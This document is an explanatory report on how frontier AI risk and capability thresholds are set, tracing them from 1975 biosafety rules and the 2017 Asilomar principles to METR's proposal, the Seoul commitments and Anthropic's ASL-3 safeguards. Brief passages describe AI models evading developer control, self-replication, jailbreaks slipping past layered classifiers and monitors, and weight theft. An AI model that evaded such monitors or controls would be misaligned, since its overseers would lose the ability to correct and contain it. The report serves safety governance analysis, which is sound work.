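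Between two such limits, many industries require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". They must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This is probably the closest established practice comes to defining "commensurate". It also includes much of what Soares wanted, because the operator compares each measure's cost with the risk it would remove. Critics have called it vague and blamed it for excessive caution and for holding back innovation.

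A threshold can also reflect ethical concerns that expected impact leaves out. Lin worried that some of the other Asilomar principles assumed consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. He told Conn that this view might permit serious harm to a few people for a greater total benefit. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons, a distinction that is lost when expected deaths are simply added up.

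It also matters how many dangers a limit covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the same total. If an AI company applied the overall limit to each threat separately, it could meet the limit for every threat while the total risk was several times too high.

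In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used thresholds like these to judge Anthropic's 2023 policy against British government guidance. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. It tentatively set the ASL-4 threshold for misuse at the point where AI became the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons.

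They read this to mean that the risk from AI would roughly equal the risk from everything else. By one estimate, the yearly probability of a biological attack or similar disaster killing more than 1,000 people was above 1% without AI. The table compares that figure with the highest risks that regulators have tolerated for events of this size. Its last column assumes exactly 1,000 deaths per event.

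| Source of the limit | Yearly probability | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implied by Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 | about 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Most lenient regulator surveyed (Britain, 1991) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Strictest regulator surveyed (Czech Republic) | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0000001 |

The regulators' figures differ by a factor of a million, so the survey is weak evidence of what level is right. But Anthropic's implied figure is a hundred times higher than the most lenient regulator's.

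The comparison is inexact because a regulator's limit normally applies to a plant running with its safety equipment in place, while ASL-4 describes the danger before a company adds the safeguards for that level. Anthropic was therefore not offering to accept a yearly risk of 1 in 100 from a finished product. The gap between that risk and the regulators' limits matters more for a model just short of ASL-4, which would need only the safeguards of the level below. Those safeguards would have to remove about 99% of the risk to bring the model within the most lenient limit.

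Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested placing ASL-4 somewhere in the regulators' range and ASL-3 a hundred times lower. They also wanted the limits to be absolute rather than relative to the risk without AI. If advances in biotechnology raised that risk to 10% a year, a relative threshold would let the risk from AI rise to 10% before ASL-4 applied. Koessler and colleagues also prefer absolute figures, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart disease means far more victims than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

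### Why developers measure capability instead

In theory, Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds to capability thresholds because risk is what people want to limit. With risk thresholds, companies could also measure every danger in the same units, and so avoid accidentally holding cyberattacks to a stricter standard than pathogens. But Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

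Suppose a regulator allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses a model to kill 1,000 people. If ten people a year would try, each attempt can have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If 1,000 people would try, the limit per attempt falls to about 1 in 10 million, even though the model is the same.

A developer can test its model, but it knows much less about how many people want to attack, what else they have access to, or how well a country's hospitals would cope. Governments hold some of this information, as Koessler and colleagues point out, while companies hold the information about their models' capabilities. There are also few past incidents to learn from. And a company that must keep its own risk estimate below a limit has a reason to estimate low, which is easy when the risk is so uncertain.

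"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" proposes using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, even though risk estimates are less reliable than measurements of capability. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests for it. The paper recommends that the risk estimate inform the threshold without dictating it, since a company may have good reasons to doubt the estimate.

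Research in 2024 found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and rarely how likely that harm was. Overlooking likelihood can make a threshold too strict if attackers have no access to the model or society is well defended, and too lenient if there are many attackers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar gap. OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to track most closely, and none sets a minimum probability. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, the capability must be measurable, the harm must be severe, the danger must be new, and the damage must be immediate or impossible to remedy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 9% for its risk-modelling method and found minimal detail on how the company determines severity and probability.

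OpenAI has since gone a little further. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, says the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the framework's risk tiers still describe a model's abilities. For instance, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI may have good estimates internally, but no tier comes with a probability that a reader could compare with the limits in aviation.

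### Models that connect capability to harm

Researchers have begun to estimate the missing probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks the risk of an attack into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The team, mostly from the non-profit SaferAI, developed the method on cyberattacks.

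Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If an AI model doubles both the number of groups and their success rate, the expected damage rises to $80 million a year.

Murray and colleagues first choose representative scenarios and estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on a relevant test, giving a best guess and a range around it. A computer draws many combinations from those ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses. The aim is to support statements such as "a model that scores above this level will probably cause more than $1 billion of damage a year", which a regulator could compare with a risk threshold. Because few people know both AI and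 the relevant field, Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, after checking them against human experts.

This approach can reveal dangers that separate capability tests miss. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, so the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the attack succeeds about 17% of the time. That makes it more than five times as likely to succeed, even though the improvement at each step doesn't look dramatic.

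The results are only as good as the experts' guesses, and there is little data on harm from AI to check those guesses against. Cybercrime is a relatively favourable case for the method, and the authors don't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as disruption to jobs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper that applies the method, presents it as an initial attempt to start moving from qualitative to quantitative assessment, as nuclear power and aviation already have.

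That move was still at an early stage in 2026. In April, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) described risk modelling for frontier AI as "nascent" and the proper use of expert judgement as underexplored. In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), from a workshop on the subject, still listed quantitative methods as a critical need.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) starts from the observation that people cannot list all the relevant events for frontier AI, a problem that more data would not solve. Any calculation of expected impact therefore leaves out some terms, and the total is too low by an unknown amount. A company could estimate its cyber risk precisely and still be badly wrong about its total risk if it has missed other kinds of events.

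Still, a numerical prediction is easier to prove wrong than a vague one. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and yearly losses barely change, Murray and colleagues can find the mistake. A company that predicted a "significant" increase could defend that prediction after almost any result.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Developers and legislators have been more willing to put numbers on the size of a catastrophe than on its probability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's 2023 definition was looser, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage only as examples of "large-scale devastation".

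Two American states have since set much lower figures in laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks. State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

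New York's original bill defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to New York State Senate records. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how an amendment replaced this with California's term and figures, which are now in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

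| Definition | People | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands dead (example) | Hundreds of billions of dollars (example) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| New York, original bill | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| California, 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
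| New York, amended 2026 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

An attack that killed 500 people could therefore count as catastrophic in California without counting as severe harm under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI uses the lower figures in its Frontier Governance Framework and notes there that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

Each definition also implies a rough exchange rate between people and money. California's is about $20 million per person killed or seriously injured, and the first version of New York's was $10 million. OpenAI's is $100 million, taking 1,000 people and $100 billion as the lowest figures that fit its definition. Probably nobody chose these rates on purpose, but adding deaths and economic losses into a single expected impact requires one, and the highest of these is ten times the lowest.

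Cut-offs also exclude harm that expected impact would include. Ten separate incidents that each killed 40 people would kill 400 in total, but none would meet the 50-person test in California or New York. Regulators in other industries also treat large single events more strictly than scattered deaths. Anderson-Samways and colleagues explain that an accident with many victims usually points to a serious safety failure, while isolated deaths are often harder to prevent.

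None of these definitions includes a numerical probability. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". This is almost the wording of principle 21, but without the probability. The legislatures of California and New York wanted developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but didn't specify whether scale includes likelihood. By magnitude alone, Lin's one-in-100-million risk to all humanity would deserve far more attention than a 10% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, even though the attack has the higher expected impact.

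## How capability thresholds came about between 2017 and 2024

OpenAI's explanation of its high bar for severe harm closely resembles principle 21 of the 2017 principles. Comparing the texts is enough to test whether the people who agreed on the principles already had the main idea behind the companies' later policies. To show that the companies would have written different policies, or none, without the principles, one would also need some record that they drew on the principles, since two groups can reach the same idea separately or take it from the same older source.

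Capability thresholds do have an older source, and it comes from the same conference centre.

### Containment to match the risk

In July 1974 a committee of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The following February, as Blue and Hogan recount, 140 scientists met at Asilomar with a handful of lawyers and journalists to agree on conditions for ending the pause.

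In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported that most of the work could go ahead behind suitable barriers. They wrote that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible and that any agreed scale of risks should have "a commensurate scale of containment", which they then provided.

| Level of risk | Experiments | Some of the precautions |
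| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating or drinking |
| Low | The new organism should be no more harmful or harder to treat than the original | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | The result could well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves; negative air pressure; host organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
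| High | The result could be a severe danger to staff or the public | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste |

Some experiments were too dangerous even for the highest containment level. Berg and colleagues wanted researchers to defer work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and batches of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products. They also wanted researchers to test the barriers. Anyone relying on bacteria being too weak to survive outside the laboratory first had to check this rigorously.

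The biologists had all four parts of a usable rule 42 years before the AI principles. The condition was the source of the DNA and what it was known to do, and the action was a level of containment. The investigator in charge decided whether a case needed more protection than the guidelines suggested. If no available containment was good enough, the experiment had to wait. Nobody could enforce this at first, so Berg and colleagues could only urge scientists to follow their proposals until national bodies had written codes. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the containment principles into guidelines for the research it funded, which gave laboratories a financial reason to comply.

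American laboratories that handle dangerous microbes now work at one of four biosafety levels, which follow the same pattern. Level 1 is for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for deadly ones such as the Ebola virus. The US government was already sorting disease agents into classes by hazard before the 1975 conference, and Berg and colleagues used the higher classes to define some of the experiments they wanted to defer.

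In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels. It noted that, unlike the pathogens covered by the highest biosafety levels, the systems covered by the higher AI levels did not yet exist. It therefore defined only the level of its current models and the next one up, and promised to define each further level before training models at the level below. It expected to need more than the four levels in the biosafety scale.

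The scientists of 1975 were closer to Anthropic's position than a modern biosafety officer is, because they too were grading things that nobody had made. They called their grades "interim assignments". But they could use the source of the DNA as a proxy for danger. They assigned most work with primate DNA to moderate containment because it was more likely than DNA from simpler organisms to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. An AI developer has no proxy as specific as that. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2023), said that the general improvement of AI was predictable but that it was very hard to predict when a model would acquire a particular skill. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously develop a rocket boost.

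### How much of the idea was there in 2017

Principles 20 and 21 repeat the rule of proportion from the 1975 statement, but unlike that statement they have no scale, no one to apply it and no provision for deferring dangerous work.

Principle 22, on recursive self-improvement, is closer to a capability threshold than any of the three principles before it, because it ties safeguards to a specific ability. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The choice of ability was also a good one, because replicating without human help was among the first abilities that developers tested for in 2023.

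The word "designed" limits principle 22, however. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, warned that developers could train models with dangerous skills "without actively seeking these capabilities". A model that learned to copy itself as a by-product of learning to program would fall outside the principle's wording, though probably not outside its purpose. Developers who only have to protect against abilities they meant to create don't need tests to know which systems the rule covers. If abilities can appear unplanned, the rule depends mainly on testing, which the 2017 principles don't cover.

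The signatories therefore anticipated the aim of capability thresholds and one example, but not tests for dangerous abilities, a commitment made before the results are known, or a pause if safeguards aren't ready. Such principles still tend to leave out the level at which they apply. In 2026, Berke and colleagues published Asilomar principles on nuclear and biological security that call on developers to assess new capabilities before release and to support stronger oversight "as risks increase", but set no threshold for either.

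### The pause letter and California's resolutions

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, which had published the principles, complained that AI developers were not following them. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), with more than 31,000 signatures, quoted the Importance Principle and added that "this level of planning and management is not happening". The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit.

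The letter set a threshold of sorts, based on a model's general power. The pause would have covered a model slightly better than GPT-4 at everything harmless, but not one that was slightly worse overall and much better at designing pathogens. The letter also set the length of the pause in months and gave no test for whether the new protocols were good enough for training to resume. Under the policies companies adopted later that year, a pause depends on a particular danger and ends when the safeguards are ready.

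The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* cited the 1975 conference as proof that scientists had paused before. Blue and Hogan point out that the biologists stopped work first and then met to write the rules for resuming it, while the AI researchers agreed on principles first and heard the call for a pause six years later. Berg, looking back in 2008, thought the 1975 approach had depended on scientists from publicly funded institutions, and warned that it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. By 2023 companies dominated frontier AI, and no leading lab announced a pause in response to the letter.

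The letter counts against the view that the principles shaped company policy. It shows that the institute that had published the principles was still using them in 2023, as a standard that the labs had failed to meet. The institute had apparently seen no sign that they had guided the labs' planning over the previous six years.

California legislators took up both the letter and the principles. *AJR 6* (2023), introduced in May, would have urged the federal government to impose the six-month moratorium, but its last recorded step was referral to a committee. *ACR 96* (2023), introduced in June, would have declared the whole legislature's support for the principles. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0, but the Senate referred it to its judiciary committee in August, and it failed there.

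Both houses of the California legislature had already endorsed the principles in 2018. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023), an analysis for the committee's hearing, describes the 2023 measure as "virtually identical" to the 2018 resolution. LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) records the Senate's vote on the earlier resolution as 39 to 0. No organisation registered support for or opposition to the 2023 version, which is unsurprising because it required nothing of anyone. The votes show that legislators respected the principles, but they are weak evidence of what happened inside AI companies. Neither resolution contains a test or threshold that a company could have adopted.

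### From tests to commitments

Two months after the pause letter, Shevlane and 20 co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and institutes proposed tests for extreme risks, which the principles lacked. They defined extreme risks as those on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One kind of test would measure whether a model could cause such harm, and the other whether it was inclined to. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition, long-term planning and self-proliferation.

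Shevlane and colleagues also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". Developers can apply this rule without estimating how many people would try to misuse the model, which makes it much easier to use than principle 21. Like any threshold that ignores likelihood, however, it doesn't distinguish probable harms from improbable ones.

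The paper proposed that developers test weaker models for warning signs before a large training run, test again during the run, and delay or pause it if the results were "sufficiently concerning". It did not specify which results would qualify, and it bound none of the companies whose staff had helped to write it. Each company could therefore decide for itself whether an alarming result justified a delay or pause.

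The idea of addressing this problem by committing in advance came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Amodei credited ARC with first suggesting responsible scaling policies, and said that he had devised the AI Safety Levels. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its policy "in the spirit of" a framework that ARC's evaluation team and Paul Christiano were developing. Christiano, who founded ARC, also co-wrote the Shevlane paper. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, published the general idea under its own name.

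METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy by two things that a developer must specify: the level of capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. METR wanted each policy to cover five subjects:

- the observations that would show it was unsafe to go on;
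- the protections that current models need;
- the tests that would give early warning;
- the response if capabilities pass the limits before protections catch up;
- the means by which outsiders and staff could check that the company was keeping its word.

In one of METR's examples, a developer that could not reliably stop users from getting its model's help with a biological weapon would have to bar everyone from using the model, including its own staff.

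METR intended the proposal to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found dangerous abilities. Principle 19 had similarly won broad support in 2017 by committing nobody to a forecast. Accepting METR's proposal is a much bigger commitment, because sceptics agree in advance to stop development if the tests prove them wrong.

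METR's proposal was partly a response to the argument over the pause. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay from October 2023, complained that advocates of a pause had no coherent policy and offered responsible scaling policies as a concrete one. METR revised its page on 26 October after some readers objected that the proposal might be seen as recommending conditional pauses over an immediate global pause that the world could reliably achieve.

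The best-documented link between the 2017 principles and capability thresholds is the institute's letter, which quoted principle 20 and made a moratorium a serious demand. METR then designed a policy that people who wanted a moratorium might accept. The connection is weak, because the letter was a reaction to GPT-4 and would probably have called for the same pause without quoting Asilomar. METR's proposal also doesn't cite the letter as its origin, and people at ARC had other reasons to want such policies.

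### Governments adopt the idea

In September 2023, as the British government prepared for an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November, its technology secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. They did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what good policies might contain. The first of its nine processes is "responsible capability scaling", under which companies set thresholds in advance, commit to extra safeguards at each one and prepare to pause if those safeguards are missing.

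The guide is more exact than METR's proposal in recommending thresholds based on "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. This would prevent a company from deciding afterwards that a result was not alarming enough. But the government conceded that the science of testing was too young for any fixed set of tests to reliably detect every identified risk. It advised companies to also consider forecasts and unexpected findings, which leave observers more room to disagree.

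The guide calls these limits risk thresholds, although it links them to dangerous capabilities. It is closer to principle 21 than the Shevlane paper was, because it also says companies should assess "low-probability risks of severe harm". The guide was not compulsory, and the government described it as a potential menu without recommending any particular combination of its contents.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, to explain how it would keep its models below them, and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy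 a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. The signatories could define their thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways.

The commitments were voluntary, and not every signatory published a framework on time. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026. The number may have grown since January 2026, when California's law began requiring frameworks from large developers.

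The table compares these documents by the four parts of operational form.

| Document | Condition | Action | Who decides | If the action is impossible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berg and colleagues, 1975 | Source and known effects of the DNA | One of four levels of containment | The investigator in charge | Defer the experiment |
| Principles 19 to 21, 2017 | None that anyone could observe | Unspecified care, planning and mitigation | "We", or nobody named | None |
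| Pause letter, 2023 | The next model would be more powerful than GPT-4 | Stop training for at least six months | AI labs | Governments impose a moratorium |
| METR, 2023 | Capabilities pass limits that the developer has set | Protections that the developer has specified | For the developer to settle | Pause |
| UK Government, 2023 | Testable observations show that a threshold has been reached | Safeguards agreed in advance | Named individuals, as a suggestion | Pause development or deployment |
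| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Thresholds that each company sets | Safeguards that keep the risk below them | People to whom the company gives the role | Do not develop or deploy |

Only the pause letter and the 1975 statement set conditions that a reader could apply without further information. METR, the British government and the Seoul signatories described the form a rule should take but left companies to choose the level of danger. A company could therefore keep its Seoul promise by setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

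### The evidence of influence

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic credits ARC, Christiano, the biosafety levels, proposals by the British, European and American authorities, and a forthcoming study on protecting models from theft. The policy does not mention the 2017 principles, and neither do Amodei's remarks at the Bletchley summit, Anthropic's reply to the British government or METR's proposal.

These documents are the most likely place for an acknowledgement of the principles, because they introduced the idea and explained where it came from. The lack of one does not prove that the principles had no influence, since people often forget where they first met an idea. The omission also concerns only the first company to adopt such a policy and the group that advised it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks later, when they could already learn from Anthropic's policy and the British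 guide, so even a reference to Asilomar in one of those frameworks would be weak evidence about where capability thresholds began.

METR wrote that responsible scaling policies could help developers move "from broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments". The move from principle 21 to a capability threshold fits that description. But METR did not single out any set of broad AI principles, and by 2023 there were many, including those of governments and of the companies themselves.

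The shared vocabulary is no better evidence that Anthropic's policy came from the Asilomar Principles. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government, that safety standards should be "commensurate with a model's potential for catastrophic risk". The word "commensurate" also appears in Principle 21 and in the biologists' 1975 statement. Anthropic's sentence directly follows one about the biosafety levels, so if the word was borrowed at all, it more likely came from biology. It is also an ordinary word among people who manage risks. The 2017 organisers had chosen the biologists' old meeting place, and their principles may resemble Anthropic's policy because both drew on the biologists' work.

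The strongest evidence that the conference influenced the thresholds is the overlap in people, at least some of whom probably remembered its discussions. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all attended. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists as signatories Hassabis, research leaders at OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, who later co-authored the Shevlane paper.

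But the organisers invited these people because they already took the dangers of AI seriously. Amodei was publishing research on accidents in AI systems in 2016, before the principles existed. That concern could explain both his attendance and the policy, even if the conference didn't influence the policy. The conference may still have helped by making the subject respectable, as the attendee who wrote on Slate Star Codex suggested at the time. If more researchers then felt able to work on catastrophic risks, the companies would have had more people to hire when they began to write their policies. Such influence would be hard to detect in a framework's text, and a guest list can't establish it. An early draft that cited the principles, or a drafter's account of using them, would be far better evidence.

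## How a capability threshold leads to safeguards

The Seoul commitments left each company to choose its own thresholds and decide what should happen when a model reaches one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written broadly similar procedures for this.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the steps. The table shows these steps for one threshold, which Anthropic called CBRN-3. This threshold covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and its safeguards are those of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

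| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | Research reports, advice from experts and forecasters | An account of who might attack, how, and what stops them now | Anthropic's staff |
| Threshold wording | The threat model | A description of the dangerous ability | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
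| Capability evaluation | The model without its safety training | Test results and a forecast of how they might improve | Researchers; the officer can order extra tests |
| Comparison | Test results and the threshold | A Capability Report | The chief executive and the officer |
| Required safeguards | The ASL-3 standards | Working protections and a Safeguards Report | Anthropic's teams build them |
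| Decision | Both reports | Release, restriction or withdrawal | The chief executive and the officer |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

### From the threat to the threshold

Anthropic requires its staff to make "a compelling case" that they have found the most likely and most damaging threat models, and that they are not overlooking one that poses substantial risk. For the CBRN-3 threshold, the imagined attackers have money and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. Knowledge is the main thing they lack, and a model could supply it. A state weapons programme already has experts and would gain less from the same help, so Anthropic wrote a separate threshold for it.

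A model reaches Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic thought this ability could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out an attack, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much.

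Whether a model's help is significant depends on what people could have done without it. Anthropic compares full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023. Suppose novices complete 20% of the steps in a trial with those resources, 35% with last year's best model and 45% with a new one. The new model's result is 25 percentage points above the 2023 figure, but only 10 above last year's. A company that compared each model only with the previous one could reach a dangerous level through a series of small increases, none of which looked significant.

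Anthropic admitted that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure exactly where the threshold should be. It kept a confidential list of specific abilities that would require stronger protection, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and an industry group. Publishing the list might help attackers, but without it outsiders have only the word "significantly" for judging whether a model has reached the threshold.

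### Testing and comparison

Under the 2025 policy, a new model needs the full set of tests if it is notably more capable than the last model fully tested. Anthropic judges this partly by effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. A model trained with twice the computing power, using methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute, which is enough to require full testing. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and tools are also enough.

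Researchers test a version of the model without the training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. They do this because an attacker might steal the model and remove that training, or find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A refusal is therefore little evidence of what the model could do for a determined attacker. The researchers also give the model the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could obtain.

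OpenAI takes similar precautions and treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can then ask for slower work such as laboratory studies. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the initial idea to release.

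Anthropic once relied more heavily on scores set in advance. Its 2023 policy would have required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that succeeded on 50% of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Since October 2024, its staff have instead had to argue that a model is far enough below each threshold. Under the 2025 policy, the company treated the model as having crossed the threshold if the chief executive and the officer did not accept the argument.

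Anthropic said it made the change because fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The test for self-copying, which had an exact threshold of 50%, supports the first reason. Anthropic later decided that the abilities it measured did not require ASL-3, and kept the test only as a checkpoint that leads to further testing.

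The new method is more flexible but harder to check. The British government had recommended conditions specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether they had been met. Under the new method, two careful people could read the same Capability Report and disagree about whether a model is "sufficiently" far below a threshold.

### The ASL-3 safeguards

ASL-3 has one standard for misuse and another for theft. In October 2024 Anthropic described its plans for preventing misuse in four layers:

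- access controls, with different safeguards for different groups of users;
- classifiers, which are AI models that check requests and answers as they appear;
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model might scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model;
- a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks.

Layers of safeguards are most useful when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests independently, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three. But a weapons question disguised as ordinary chemistry might get past the model, the classifier and the monitor for the same reason, in which case the second and third layers add little protection.

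Anthropic also requires red-teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses. The tests must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy doesn't specify how many hours of testing are needed or what counts as a pass. Some trusted users can have a version with weaker filters if vetting, monitoring and other controls give equivalent protection.

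The standard against theft protects the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. It covers theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, as well as by state hackers who attack many targets at once. It does not cover theft by states that target Anthropic in particular or by about ten private groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. Its planned controls included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights and using fake weights to catch intruders.

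In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than theft. This is planning in proportion to expected impact, because the effort goes where Anthropic expects most of the harm. But an insider who put stolen weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The argument holds only if such a leak is unlikely enough, and Anthropic published no estimate of its likelihood.

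Once the safeguards are ready, the chief executive and the officer decide whether the safeguards meet the standard. Before release, they must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that advises on changes to the policy, but don't need approval from either. Researchers also check that the model has not reached a higher threshold.

If the safeguards were not ready, the 2025 policy required temporary measures with the same level of assurance. Anthropic might block answers on a dangerous subject or have a weaker model give them. If that failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was theft, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of equally capable models until it met the security standard. These rules cover all four parts of operational form, although the condition and the required action both depend heavily on judgment. Anthropic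 dropped the unconditional commitment to pause in February 2026.

### Three companies' designs

Anthropic's 2023 AI Safety Levels (ASLs) used a single scale to classify both models and safeguards. Anthropic placed a chess program at ASL-1. ASL-2 covered models that could give some weapons information unavailable from a search engine, but too unreliably to be useful. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomy. A model therefore moved to a higher level even if it was dangerous in only one way. In October 2024, Anthropic gave each dangerous ability its own threshold and used the levels to describe only safeguards.

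Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. Its four thresholds cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in positions where it could do serious damage, and automated research. Unlike the other two companies' frameworks, it has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

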